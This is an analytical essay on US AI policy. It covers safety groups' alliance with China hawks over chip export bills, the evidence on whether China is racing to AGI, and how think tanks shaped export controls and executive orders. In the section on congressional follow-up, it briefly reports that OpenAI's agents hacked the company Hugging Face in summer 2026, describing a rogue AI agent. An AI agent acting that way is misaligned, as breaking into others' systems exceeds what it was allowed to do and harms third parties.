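Beall had been blunter with the technologists a month earlier. He told them that AGI mattered more than competition with China and that export controls might have come too late. He wanted a "grand bargain" with Beijing and research on controlling AI funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he raised nationalising AI development as a last resort. His written statement to the committee left out the research funding and nationalisation, and reduced the grand bargain to "maybe there could be a deal." He still suggested a treaty with China, even though the committee was created to compete with it.

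Safety commentators liked the result. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a LessWrong forum post about the hearing, quotes Peter Wildeford, who accepted Beall's two challenges and added a third, mass unemployment. The post also praises Beall's closing remarks on unemployment.

Beall had warned the technologists that treating the two races as one "invites catastrophe." But the races are hard to separate, because they use the same chips, companies and models. A data centre built to beat China in business can also be used to train a superintelligence. Some policies fit the distinction. Giving soldiers better access to existing models mostly affects the first race, and keeping chips from China slows a rival in both. But the "deregulation and acceleration" that Beall also recommended would speed up American developers in both races, including the one he thought nobody could win.

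He still wanted some regulation. According to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he blamed a "regulatory overcorrection" for the country's shortage of nuclear power and recommended smart federal guardrails for AI now. Janet Egan and her colleagues at CNAS later drew a similar lesson from nuclear power.

### The GAIN AI Act

The alliance's first big test was Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act. Under the bill, a chipmaker that wanted a licence to sell to China would first have to offer the chips to American companies. If none wanted them, the sale could go ahead, provided the foreign customer was not getting a better price. The rule also covered Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

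On 9 September 2025, Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former under secretary of the army, wrote to the Senate with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. Their letter calls the bill an "America First pro-innovation" measure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Carson and Cass argued that chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans. In late 2024, Nvidia's newest chips were sold out about a year ahead. If Nvidia was right that there was no shortage, they wrote, the bill would cost it nothing, because it could serve every American customer and then sell to China.

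This was a clever answer to Nvidia, although a licensing procedure takes time even when chips are plentiful. Although the group was founded to promote responsible AI, it didn't mention catastrophic risk in the letter. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund used similar language in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, calling the bill "America First, for AI".

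The bill's supporters had different reasons for backing it. Banks promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as a way to put Americans first. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said it would keep small businesses and startups from waiting behind China's technology giants for chips, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, wanted to protect their own supply.

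Former national-security officials were worried about Beijing. MacKenzie reports in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and David Feith joined Carson and Cass in signing a letter supporting the bill. They signed it the same week that Trump discussed chip sales with Xi Jinping. Carson said that if Americans wanted their labs to develop the best AI, they should "sell the chips to U.S. labs first."

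Most of those labs kept quiet. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that an AI company had reason not to offend Nvidia, because "they can move you to the back of the line."

### What Nvidia and Sacks replied

Nvidia said the bill tried to solve a problem that did not exist, arguing that selling the weaker H20 to China did not affect its supply of better chips to Americans. McGrail answered that both chips used the same components and factories, so Nvidia could make more of the better ones instead. The analyst Paul Triolo partly sided with Nvidia, suggesting that a wait of several months might be normal for such chips. Nvidia also compared the bill to the Biden administration's worldwide chip rules, which it said were based on "doomer science fiction." The safety groups had kept their fears about AI out of the case for the bill, but an opponent could still bring them up.

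At the White House, David Sacks also argued from competition. According to Lawfare, he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that opposes the bill, quotes a July speech in which Trump said the greatest threat was to "forfeit the race" and drive America's partners to a rival technology. Both sides said they were trying to beat China, so a senator who accepted that goal still had to decide whether selling or withholding chips would achieve it.

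By late September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the bill, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still passed it in October as part of the annual defence bill, but the House version had no similar provision. In November, White House officials called important House members, including the majority leader, Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose it, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported.

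Negotiators left the bill out in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes the struggle as China hawks and AI safety advocates against Nvidia and other companies. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) later said that the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule had incorporated the core principles of his bill, but the same rule let H200s go to China.

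### Tracking the chips

The safety groups' second bill, the Chip Security Act, dealt with smuggling. Republican Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House with Democrat Bill Foster on 15 May 2025. Republican Tom Cotton led the Senate version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original text required exporters to verify the location of advanced chips within 180 days. Officials would then study further protections, such as ways to detect tampering or slow a chip down, which could become compulsory within two years.

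One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out Shanghai. The method depends on the chip having a secret key that a smuggler can't copy to another machine.

That September, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that smugglers had taken an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for H20s alone was about 1.8 million, so imported chips mattered a great deal. The fund also cited the Chinese military's use of American chips and the surveillance of Uyghurs.

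Like the Institute for Progress, it thought tracking would let officials approve more exports. None of these arguments concerned AI that escapes human control.

In March 2026 the fund formally endorsed the bill. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also endorsed it and wrote of a "global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party." Much of the two groups' material was nearly interchangeable.

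The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, adding that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

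The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker text that month. It gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let periodic audits count in place of location signals. Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who worries about AI risk and claims no legal expertise, rightly objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could move smuggled chips before an inspection unless inspectors came at random or on very short notice. Rehman also expected advanced AI to arrive before some of the bill's deadlines.

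### The second attempt, in 2026

In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the administration's approval of H200 sales by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would give Congress the kind of say over chip exports that it has over arms sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). A wave of conservative influencers attacked it in January. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* said they seemed to be reading from the same script and suggested that somebody was paying them.

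In July 2026 senators put three chip bills into a planned amendment to the next defence bill. ARI had endorsed all three, according to Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they had come to contain by 4 December:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
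| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules |

A scandal at Nvidia helped the bills more than any letter did. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, reportedly with a customer's executive who the American government believed had spied for China. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that members of both parties demanded investigations and talked of adding tougher chip controls to the defence bill. Huang resigned but returned 11 days later.

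On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, had just agreed to attach them to the defence package. Senator Banks complained to Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill the year before.

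Congress had not yet passed the package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending.

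### Was the bargain a good one?

There are good arguments for the tactic. Chip controls would protect the American lead, which by Parrack's reasoning gives the United States room to slow down. Tracking chips could also support an agreement to slow down, since inspectors can't verify a limit on large AI projects without knowing where the chips are. The same records would help keep chips from Russia, Iran and others who might misuse them. So someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe can sincerely support these bills.

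The alliance also got results. The chip campaign had the support of the chairmen of powerful committees, while the groups that asked for responsible AI bills in 2024 were appealing to goodwill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) backed another bill against chip smuggling, which passed the Senate in 2026, according to its *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*.

But the arguments that won those allies can easily be turned against safety rules. Carson and Cass warned that "If America falls behind on compute, we risk falling behind on innovation." A senator who has learned from the safety groups to judge policy this way will see making American companies test a new model for three months before release as a loss to China, and a longer pause as surrender. The groups can reply that an American lead leaves room for the delay, but few of their letters and briefings for the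 chip bills make that point.

The GAIN AI Act would also have moved chips from Chinese companies to American ones, including those whose systems the safety groups fear. This might have widened the American lead, but it would have sped up the work the groups want to make safer. ARI endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act a year after Beall told Congress that one of the two races had no winner. According to Banks's office, the bill directs the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the AI race against China.

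Beall's version of the tactic is better than the chip campaign's because he used the first race to introduce the second. Someone who read only the case for the Chip Security Act would have learned that China steals chips, while a member of Congress who heard Beall at least learned why a treaty with China might be necessary.

Other groups would not argue for an American victory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, and PauseAI, a protest group, campaigns for a global pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and Sanders wanted countries to work together on it. Advocates of a halt don't have to reconcile telling Congress to win a race with warning that the race is dangerous. But Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*,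 judged that recent bills such as the Sanders and Casar ban were not advancing.

### Did the allies support safety rules?

There was little sign of it by late 2026. That summer, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sanders, Casar and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan called for hearings, and 20 House members wrote to the speaker. None of the three had led the campaign for chip controls. In early September, Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing.

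Congress responded much faster to the Nvidia scandal. The chairmen of three House committees, John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, arranged a closed-door session with Huang on 1 December, which lasted more than 11 hours. Scott's committee questioned him in public two days later and authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary. Moolenaar and Crawford had sponsored the Chip Security Act, and Mast had written the AI OVERWATCH Act. The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress was in recess or campaigning for much of the late summer, and an affair with a suspected spy is easier to understand than a rogue AI agent. Even so, the safety groups' allies acted faster when the danger came from China.

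Some members of both parties did take an interest in the models themselves. In October a bipartisan Senate bill proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI companies that work for the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would not apply to developers of advanced AI that have no military contracts.

Foster is the clearest example of a chip-bill sponsor who worries about both races. When Beall spoke to the technologists in May 2025, he credited Foster with the point that the resources for AGI might grow exponentially once AI began to improve itself. But Foster was making that point within weeks of introducing the Chip Security Act, so the campaign for the act can't have persuaded him.

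## Is China racing to AGI, and can talk of a race start one?

The race argument depends on Beijing wanting AGI. The campaign for chip controls did not, since a member of Congress might want to keep chips from China's army or factories anyway. By late 2026 several Chinese companies were openly trying to build AGI, and the Chinese government was more interested in the idea than it had been two years earlier. But there was no good public evidence that the government had made getting there first a national goal. Some critics think American talk of a race could lead it to do so, though their evidence is mostly indirect.

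### What counts as AGI, and who counts as China

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. A bar in Shanghai calls itself the "AGI Bar", and people there joke that it is all about bubbles. Qian treats the name as a business buzzword.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at them. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, first used the term at a meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a sceptic, considers which meaning the leaders intended. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the party newspaper People's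 Daily contrasted the term with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages. Party media often clarify leadership statements in this way, so the sceptic has the stronger case. The believer replies, reasonably, that the leaders could hardly have discussed the subject that spring without considering human-level machines.

Chinese AI companies define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That is close to the usual American definition. But the companies see AGI as one long-term goal among several, so they can sincerely want it without believing that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else.

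### What the companies want and what they can afford

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argued that because wages make up half of the world's output, a machine able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Robin Li of Baidu was much less confident and said nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

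These ambitions are good evidence that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but those companies had far less money for it than their American rivals. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $52 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years, or some $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024, by ChinaTalk's figures. The gap later grew. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told Congress, in testimony published by Brookings, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year.

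Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because a company may want a huge data centre but lack the chips or investors. Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns. Chan also says that Chinese developers concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and machines that work in the physical world partly because their access to capital and computing power is limited. If those limits eased, some companies might well follow the American route.

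The Chinese state has moved closer to at least one AI company, DeepSeek. In early 2025 DeepSeek got all its money from its parent company, High-Flyer. By 2026 it was partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society, and its valuation rested partly on an expectation that the government would underwrite its success. Founder Liang Wenfeng's stated aim of building AGI is therefore better evidence of the state's plans than it was in 2024, although a government can have many reasons for owning part of a national champion.

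### What the government has done

Some American analysts think China has already joined the race. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, saw DeepSeek's rise as confirmation of a race to AGI and described AGI as a goal the company shares with China's national government. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that follows China, argued that AGI was now "written into China's operating system for modernization". It traced this to a 2018 Politburo session on AI, and then through AGI initiatives in Beijing and other provinces from 2020.

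The foundation also found AGI-linked targets in the AI Plus plan of August 2025, the government's main programme for spreading AI through the economy. But Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the plan, and in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in it. He added that the government understood why AGI mattered but put more emphasis on spreading AI. The Jamestown analysts may have counted targets for general-purpose AI, or for wide adoption, as targets for AGI. Such targets appear throughout Chinese policy, but they don't show that China is racing to build AGI first.

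Other official statements fit the second reading better. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, state television called for an "application-oriented approach" in its headline, according to the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI). China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

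The programmes that do have AGI in their name are smaller than they sound. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects aimed for data centres of 1,024 chips by 2025, about 1 percent of the size of the largest American clusters. Zhu Songchun, who leads one of the two Beijing institutes that SCSP had counted as national AGI programmes, doubts that making language models bigger will produce AGI and thinks a machine has to act in the physical world. His institute is pursuing AGI, but it is hardly competing with OpenAI on computing power.

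### The chips nobody has pooled

How China distributes its chips is better evidence of what its government wants than how much it spends. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. A government determined to build AGI could have put a tenth of them into one cluster of 100,000, a size American companies were already building. Instead the chips went to many smaller clusters, and a good number of them sat underused. The trillion yuan that Bank of China promised for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year, was also spread across robotics, new materials, drones and other fields.

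As of spring 2026, Transformer reported no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. China could still have a secret programme, but it would be about as hard to hide as the American one that Dan Hendrycks had in mind.

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg of the review commission said that China was racing towards AGI. His claim was easier to defend in 2026, but it still went beyond the public evidence. By then DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones, and its founder had met Xi Jinping. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but a government that had chosen a path would probably not talk about exploring several. That August Jacob Stokes of CNAS judged that AGI was moving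 up Beijing's list of priorities but might never become its guiding aim.

### Does copying American models count as racing?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. The two chairmen wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to distil leading American models, and that state funds and subsidised computing were helping these companies survive heavy losses. They no longer thought it safe to assume that China was six months behind in every field. In September an American developer had found that the latest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, had seemed too dangerous for general release.

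All this is serious for anyone who runs a hospital or a bank, but it is weaker evidence of a race to be first, because a developer can distil only a model that someone else has built. Distillation suits the "fast follower" strategy that Karl Mueller of RAND thought China might choose. A follower that relied entirely on copying would slow down if the Americans did. Chinese companies also do original work, so they would not stop, but distillation gives Washington less reason to fear that a pause would let China race ahead.

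The committees themselves concluded that the state's support had a different purpose, which was to win customers abroad with cheap open models and make them dependent on Chinese technology. That is the contest over diffusion that David Sacks had in mind, and China could win it without building AGI.

### The "dangerous fiction"

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, so he does not think the technology is harmless. He and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods probably would not achieve it.

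In a later book chapter he called the story of a race for global dominance the "most dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He points out that many who promote the story gain from it through investments or looser regulation. Transformer's history, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives an early example. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

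The word "fiction" fits the strongest version of the story much better than it fits the rivalry as a whole. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries will compete in AI, but denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance.

He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. In his scenario, American leaders announce a race and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them and put their own resources into AGI. Americans then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues share this worry. The first step is plausible, because in Predd and colleagues' RAND exercises, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive policies.

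The game that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND shows when talk of a race could start one. In the earlier example with a large shared danger, a country does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose Chinese leaders put that chance at 70 percent, and a year of American speeches lowers it to 60. They would then do best to accelerate, even though neither the technology nor the American laboratories had changed. If the danger is small, China would race whatever it expected the Americans to do. So talk can start a race only between countries that would both have preferred to avoid one.

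### The missile gap

In 1957, at the start of the missile-gap scare that Garrison Lovely recalled, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the Air Force estimated 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, an Arms Control Association article by the former Senate intelligence staffer Greg Thielmann.

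Thielmann blames part of the error on confusing what the Soviets could build with what they probably would. The Pentagon didn't begin to base its estimates on what the Soviets would probably build until January 1960. People who argue from Chinese capabilities can easily make the same mistake. China could have pooled 100,000 chips in 2024, but that isn't evidence that it was going to.

The error also suited the Air Force, which wanted a larger budget, and John F. Kennedy, who used the gap in his presidential campaign. It suited Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. A Chinese founder who promises AGI to investors has a similar reason to exaggerate.

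The comparison is weaker evidence that alarm makes a rival race. The Soviet Union did build a large missile force later in the 1960s, but by then it faced a large American one, which was reason enough to build its own. Better intelligence could also settle the argument over Soviet missiles in 1961 because missiles can be counted, but a satellite picture of a data centre won't show whether its owners are trying to build AGI or serve customers.

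The original Manhattan Project is a closer parallel in one respect. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, yet Germany decided against a crash programme in 1942. Their fear was still reasonable, since they could not have known this at the start. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warned about such mistaken "sprints" four months before ChatGPT appeared, but acknowledged that not every sprint is a mistake. It recommended vigorous intelligence-gathering and a sober reading of the results.

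### Has American talk hurt China's safety advocates?

The most direct report comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

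That is one remark at one meeting, and the speaker had a reason to want Americans to soften their language, but it is still believable. Anyone in Beijing who proposes slower or more careful development has to explain why China should hold back while the Americans promise to dominate it. American safety groups face the same difficulty in Congress.

American policy may have done more harm than talk of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Both decisions made it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

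But it is difficult to find an effect on Chinese policy so far, even after several years of loud American talk of a race. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that called for AI to be safe and controllable. The AI Plus plan, which followed a month later, emphasized adoption. If Beijing had decided to race in response to the Action Plan, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 was an obvious place to show it, but its line on AGI was cautious. Officials may have drafted much of these documents before the American announcement, and a change could take years to appear.

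### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of the race argument can reply that the rivalry began before the talk of a race. China set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014 and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017. Transformer itself traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Washington was reacting to Beijing, at least at first. This is good evidence that Americans didn't invent the competition, but it doesn't show that the competition was ever about AGI.

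They can also argue that China would have noticed AGI without any help from Washington think tanks. The evidence for this is strong. ChatGPT was a public product, and the Politburo took up general AI within months of its release. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI delusional, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was almost making him believe in it. Still, a government that learns from the technology that AGI is possible may learn from its rival's speeches that coming second would be intolerable, which is the belief that makes countries race.

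Finally, officials need warning. CSET points out that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI, and a government that waited for proof of a Chinese AGI programme might learn of it late. But analysts can warn officials without declaring a race. The difference affects policy, because officials who hear that China might change course will want better intelligence, while those who hear that it is already racing to AGI will want a Manhattan Project. At a January 2026 panel, participants told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that shorter forecasts for AGI strengthened the case for early planning, but also cautioned against describing the competition with China as a simple or symmetric race.

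### Second thoughts among people who feared AI

After the review commission called for such a project in November 2024, some effective altruists blamed their own movement. One participant in an online discussion described crying all day over the recommendation and thought the movement had contributed to it. The argument was that Aschenbrenner had learned much from people in the movement and might never have written his essay without them. Another objected that this was like blaming every physicist of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

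The deeper criticism concerned export controls, which many in the movement had celebrated as a success. One participant called them a declaration of hostility and thought they were hard to justify unless a race was coming anyway. Another had believed from the start that they would make an arms race worse. The controls may be more likely than the essays and briefings to have pushed China toward a race, since Chinese companies felt the loss of chips directly, while few people in Beijing needed to read Aschenbrenner. But if The Wire China article is right that fear of losing an AGI race helped motivate the controls, the essays and briefings could have affected China through them.

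### What would show an effect?

ChinaTalk suggests two signs that China had begun to race: the government or major investors would start radically centralising resources, and their public tone would change. Neither sign would show that American talk of a race was the cause, since China might do both simply because AI had become so capable.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to look at timing and at the reasons officials gave. If Chinese policy changed soon after American declarations, when there was little technical news, the talk would be a likely cause. If it changed after a breakthrough, the technology would be the better explanation. Budget requests, internal speeches or party commentaries that cited American plans as the reason for a Chinese programme would be stronger evidence that the talk mattered. So would repeated interviews with Chinese advisers who had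 argued for safety rules, especially if they described specific proposals that failed because of something Washington had said.

Timing alone often won't show what made a Chinese official keener on AGI. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, so an official whose interest grew that week could have been responding to either event.

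## How much did these institutions change government policy?

American officials' motives are nearly as hard to establish as Chinese officials', although more of the Americans have talked to reporters. The best evidence that these institutions changed policy comes from the October 2022 chip controls, because some of their staff took government jobs and turned their own proposals into rules. They had much less success under Donald Trump, whom company executives could call directly. By 2026, the behaviour of AI models seemed to influence officials more than any think tank did.

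### What would count as influence?

An institution has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what the government would have done in 2022 without the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), so the evidence of influence is always indirect.

People who move from an institution into office take their ideas with them, but an official may have hired them because he already agreed. If a policy's text repeats an institution's proposal, that is weak evidence of influence when many others in Washington wanted the same thing, and stronger evidence when the proposal was unusual. A report can't have caused a decision made before it was published. Officials can also say who persuaded them, and their testimony is most useful when they have no reason to flatter the institution or themselves.

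Even a clear case of influence may have nothing to do with AGI. A think tank can win chip controls by arguing about missiles.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Chris McGuire led research at Eric Schmidt's national AI commission, which recommended export controls in 2021. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on the chips and chip-making equipment going to China. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, as had Jason Matheny, who had led CSET.

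Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the same law that lets non-profits lend staff to the government, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors did not cover his salary, unlike Horizon's donors, who cover its fellows' salaries. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

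There is also good testimony that these institutions influenced policy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. A former Commerce Department official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in."

But they were building on earlier decisions. Trump's first administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. McGuire himself credits that administration with showing that the tools existed. During the transition, Biden's incoming team also told the new staff to start work on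 controls for chip-making equipment. Biden wanted the chip controls kept narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China.

Without these people, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking, but it seems less likely that it would have banned sales of AI chips to China. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry consultancy, called the ban one of the biggest surprises, which suggests that the idea was not yet common outside a small circle. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the controls a landmark in US-China relations.

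The date had other causes. Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, made quick action easier to defend. In December, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) still left open whether Washington should have taken more time to win its allies' support.

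Transformer attributes the controls partly to fear that China would reach AGI first. Some of the people who wrote them may have had that fear, but ChatGPT was not yet out, and the official case didn't depend on AGI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described to The Wire China the strategic, military and intelligence advantages of leading AI models. A month before the controls, he had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips, where it had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. That position could easily lead to the race argument, even though it doesn't require a belief in AGI.

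### Biden's executive order and memorandum

RAND's part in the October 2023 executive order is well documented, since RAND admits to some of it. Ted Cruz wrote in a hostile letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee released, that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee.

The fact that all six of Alstott's recommendations appeared in Biden's order is better evidence of how closely RAND was working with the White House than of who came up with the ideas. Alstott testified on 19 September, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. Much of such a long order must have been drafted by the time Alstott testified, and RAND staff were helping with the drafting, so he may have been recommending things he knew were already in it.

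This influence did little to advance the race argument, because the section that RAND worked on most required American companies to report on their own models. It also did not last, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent, but Congress passed no such law.

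The same section of the order called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. It required defence and intelligence agencies to adopt leading AI models faster and officials to protect the American AI industry from foreign spies. It also made the AI Safety Institute AI companies' main contact for testing. Buchanan was by then the White House's special adviser on AI, so someone from CSET was again close to the drafting.

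The race argument was probably strongest inside government around this time. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular with officials after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior staff wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch." But an outgoing administration has a motive to describe its record that way. Officials could also have picked up these ideas from the companies as easily as from CSET or RAND, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic was making the same case in public.

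### Did Trump's plans pursue AGI at all?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race in its first line but sets no goal of reaching AGI. Two of the president's main AI advisers would not have wanted one. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong," and David Sacks measured victory by the spread of American technology. The White House thus kept the race argument's urgency and its focus on China as the rival, but dropped AGI as the goal.

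That gave the administration less reason to keep chips from China. In August 2025 it reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips there, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

The plan's measures are hard to trace to any one institution. Several match what the Institute for Progress had requested, but OpenAI had also asked for faster data centre construction and more use of AI in government. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and cites the need to beat it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The plan's promise of research into how AI models work internally is slightly stronger evidence of the institutions' influence, because a company thinking about next year's revenue had less reason to ask for it. However, safety researchers of all kinds had wanted such research for years.

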